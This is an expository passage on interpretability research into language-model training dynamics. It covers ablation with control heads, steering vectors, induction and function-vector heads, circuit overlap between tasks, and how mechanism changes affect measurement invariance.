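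Almost any damage to a model can lower its score, so researchers need to compare the effect of disabling the part they suspect with the effect of disabling a similar part that has no suspected role.

| | Reading | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact checkpoint | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Suspected head disabled | 50 | 48 | 69 |
| Control head disabled | 78 | 73 | 68 |

Disabling the suspected head lowers the reading score by 28 points more than disabling the control does, and the arithmetic score by 25 more, but has no extra effect on translation. Without the translation result, we couldn't rule out that every task needs this head. If reading and arithmetic share a mechanism, both effects should also be absent at early checkpoints and appear when the mechanism forms.

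Ablation tests whether the model needs a part. To test whether changing a representation is enough to change the behaviour, researchers also use steering. They add a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state and check whether the output changes as intended.

### Telling the meanings of a word apart

The word "lamb" means an animal in "friendly lamb" and meat in "marinated lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied when Pythia models learn to separate such meanings. They used 504 pairs of sentences containing the same noun, along with people's ratings of how related the noun's two meanings were. At each checkpoint, they measured the distance between the model's internal states for the noun in the two sentences and calculated how much of the variation in people's ratings these distances explained (*R*²).

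The clearest improvements came at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The 14M model was already close to its final *R*² of 0.15 by step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training. Larger models kept improving, and the 410M model reached 0.52, compared with 0.64 for agreement among people.

Rivière and Trott then looked for heads that direct attention from "lamb" to "marinated". In the 14M model, heads (3,1) and (3,2) began to do so at about the same time as the *R*² rose. The timing suggests a connection, but many things in a model change around step 1,000.

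With words inserted between the clue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head (3,1) still attended to "friendly", but head (3,2) mostly attended to "of". Head (3,2) therefore seems to attend mainly to the previous word, which in the original sentences was always the clue.

To test whether the model used these heads, the researchers disabled them separately and together at all 154 checkpoints. They either zeroed the weights that direct a head's attention or restored those weights to their values from step 1. Heads (3,3) and (3,4) in the same layer served as controls. From around step 1,000, disabling the suspected heads did more harm than disabling the controls. Averaged over training, it removed a larger share of the intact model's *R*² than disabling the controls did, by 21 percentage points when the weights were zeroed and 33 when they were restored. The lack of an earlier effect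 is only limited evidence that the model wasn't yet using the heads, because *R*² was near zero then and could hardly fall.

Disabling head (3,1) did more harm earlier in training, while disabling head (3,2) did more harm later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton".

In the 410M model, the effect was about 30 times smaller, and it was absent in the layer that best matched people's ratings. This model has 384 heads, compared with 24 in the 14M model, so several probably have overlapping functions. If either of two heads can supply the same information, the ability is lost only when both are disabled. A small effect from disabling one head is therefore weak evidence that the head has no role. Trott also cautions against calling the heads in the 14M model "disambiguation heads", since they may do something simpler that happens to help with this task.

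Nine more runs of the 14M model with different seeds improved at similar steps. But the head that attended most strongly to the clue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest, so researchers have to match heads across runs by what they do rather than by their position.

The seeds also improved sharply at similar steps in a second ability, preferring "wooden beam" to "beam wooden". This preference predicted the *R*² better than the training step did. Rivière and Trott tested the ablations only on word meanings, so we don't know whether the two abilities share heads or merely develop together. Measuring both abilities after each ablation would help settle this.

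### Induction heads and two kinds of learning from a prompt

The best-known claim of this kind concerns induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers work together. The first adds information about the previous token to each token's internal state. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared, and makes the model more likely to repeat it. After a passage about Mrs Dursley, a model with induction heads is more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs", and so becomes worse at predicting "Mrs Potter".

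Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models normally develop hardly any in-context learning, but they did develop it when the researchers changed the design so that a head could match on the previous token directly. In small models without MLP blocks, disabling induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

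They had no ablations for their largest models, and they warned that the mechanism might change later in training while the score stayed constant.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) revised this account in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, a study of 12 models from 70M to 7B parameters. They measured in-context learning by few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a new problem after ten worked examples. They also considered function-vector heads, whose average output over a task's prompts forms that task's function vector. Adding their output to a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers makes the correct answer more likely.

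Disabling either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy, but some heads score highly as both types. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above 1B parameters, disabling induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. Induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads on the loss difference used by Olsson and colleagues in models above 345M parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Few-shot accuracy and this loss difference have both been called in-context learning, but they depended on partly different mechanisms.

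In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector one. The order is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, and they propose testing it by removing induction heads during training.

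Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. The early and late gains may therefore come from different mechanisms. Repeating the ablations at intermediate checkpoints would show when accuracy shifts from depending on one to the other.

### Whether two tasks use the same parts

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) compares how much reversed addition and reversed subtraction rely on each of a transformer's 36 attention heads at four training checkpoints. It replaces each head's output in turn with that head's average output and measures how much accuracy on each task falls. At each checkpoint, the average absolute difference between the two tasks' accuracy drops across heads measures how far they rely on different heads.

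This measure can mislead early in training. Before the model has learned either task, disabling a head doesn't lower the score on either one, so the maps are nearly identical and the tasks appear to rely on the same heads. The comparison is informative only once both scores are clearly above chance.

Li and Subramani (2026) had the same problem when they studied OLMo 2 1B checkpoints in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Accuracy was near chance for most of training, so the effects of disabling parts were hard to interpret. Their main results come from five finished models and six tasks. For each task, they identified a circuit, the set of parts that seemed to contribute most to the answers. They then tested each task with its own circuit disabled and with those of the other five tasks disabled.

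| Parts in the circuit | Extra accuracy lost from disabling a task's own circuit, first method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons within MLP blocks | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

When the circuits consisted of whole parts, disabling another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as disabling its own, even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. In one model, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. Harm to both tasks when whole parts are disabled is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share a method, because they can depend on the same parts without working in the same way.

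Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, though few neurons recurred across questions from the same task. Only the ARC Easy and ARC Challenge circuits clearly overlapped, which fits the evidence from score correlations and short branches of other models that these two benchmarks are connected. Their shared answer format probably doesn't fully explain the overlap, because another multiple-choice task among the six overlapped little with either.

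If disabling a small set of neurons harms two tasks and spares several others, that is good evidence that one mechanism serves both in this model at this checkpoint. Correlations between scores can't provide such evidence. But ablation doesn't show that learning one task helped the model learn the other. The clamping experiments also showed that a part can speed up learning and be redundant afterwards.

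### When steering begins to work

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested steering at different points in training. They took a checkpoint of Crystal every 15,000 steps and lightly fine-tuned each one on dialogue. For each of six emotions, they compared the model's internal states on contrasting prompts, extracted the main direction of difference, and added it to ten layers. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in the resulting text.

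Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, even though the model could already express anger when prompted. It then quickly became effective. Steering towards fear also began to work relatively early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust worked later and only weakly. Failing to steer a model along one direction therefore doesn't show that it lacks the capability.

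The exact timing is less certain because She and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 40 at every checkpoint. If the model's internal states grow or shrink during training, the same addition affects them more strongly at some checkpoints than at others.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) used steering to study how models find facts in a prompt. Suppose the prompt states that Alice eats the apple and Bob eats the pear. Zhou measured how the internal state changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob, then repeated this with the facts in the opposite order. The change should be the same both times if the model represents the question by the person's name, and should reverse if the model represents it by the fact's place in the list.

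In OLMo 2 7B, the two changes were almost identical after 5 billion training tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. By 42 billion tokens, the similarity had fallen to −0.61. By then the model had switched from names to order of mention, while still answering only about half of the questions correctly.

Zhou also took the average change from other lists and added it to the internal state for a question about a new list. If order of mention guides the answer, this should make the model answer with the fact in the corresponding place. In layer 16, the rate at which it did so peaked at 50.1%, at 210 billion tokens. Using the change measured in the new list itself, which sets a rough upper limit, gave 56.8%. The effect in layer 16 then declined as the representation moved to other layers, so someone who tested only that layer would have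 concluded that the mechanism was fading.

### Steady scores from changing parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to turn attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

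Different heads do these jobs at different points in training. In the 160M model, head (4,6) began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. A head that helped with counting upwards lost this function near the end of training, as another head gained it. Performance stayed stable once the models had learned the tasks.

To check whether the method for the name task also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues disabled the connections for each step at successive checkpoints. They divided the effect by the effect of disabling every connection that could have fed into that step. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer, and it did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed. The model seems to have kept its method while replacing the parts that carried it out. But other connections may also have contributed,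 and Tigges and colleagues note that harder tasks may allow a wider range of methods.

They also suggest that self-repair, in which other parts make up for a missing one, may help keep performance stable. Self-repair would make ablation underestimate a part's normal role. If a head contributes 30 points and other parts immediately make up 25 of them when it is disabled, its measured effect is only 5 points.

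*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found a similar turnover of induction heads in three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Of the heads that passed a test for induction either when such heads first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. In OLMo 1B this was because new heads joined, but in the other two models strong early heads also dropped out. Some of these later attended mainly to the first token of any text, and disabling them no longer mattered. Others came to detect repeated tokens and remained important, although they no longer passed the test. A head's attention pattern therefore does not fully show whether disabling it would affect the model.

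A part can even go from helpful to harmful. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a head that contributes to a task early in training, but by step 32,000, removing it improves the result. Disabling the same head at every checkpoint would not reveal whatever had replaced it.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a change of mechanism that the score did not reveal. Pythia models first learned grammatical agreement, which later came to depend mostly on a small number of neurons. In seed 3 of the 410M model, one of the two outlier runs in PolyPythias, this concentration partly reversed while performance on agreement held up. Further training then restored the concentration.

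Such changes matter for measurement invariance, the assumption that a test relates to a capability in the same way throughout a training run. If one head replaces another that does the same job, the assumption can still hold, because the same questions should stay easy or hard for the model. A change of method is more likely to violate it. Suppose a test has 50 questions that a model can answer by copying from the prompt and 50 that require it to apply a rule. An early checkpoint that mostly copies gets 45 of the first kind and 15 of the second right, while a later one that mostly applies the rule gets 30 of each. Both score 60%, so the growth curve is flat although the model has changed how it answers.

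Correlations with other tasks would then be misleading too. The total score might track other copying tasks early in the run and rule-based tasks later, so a single correlation across the whole run would average two different relationships. Ablation can show roughly when the model's method changed. Researchers could then rank the questions by difficulty before and after that point, and analyse the two periods separately if the ranking has changed.
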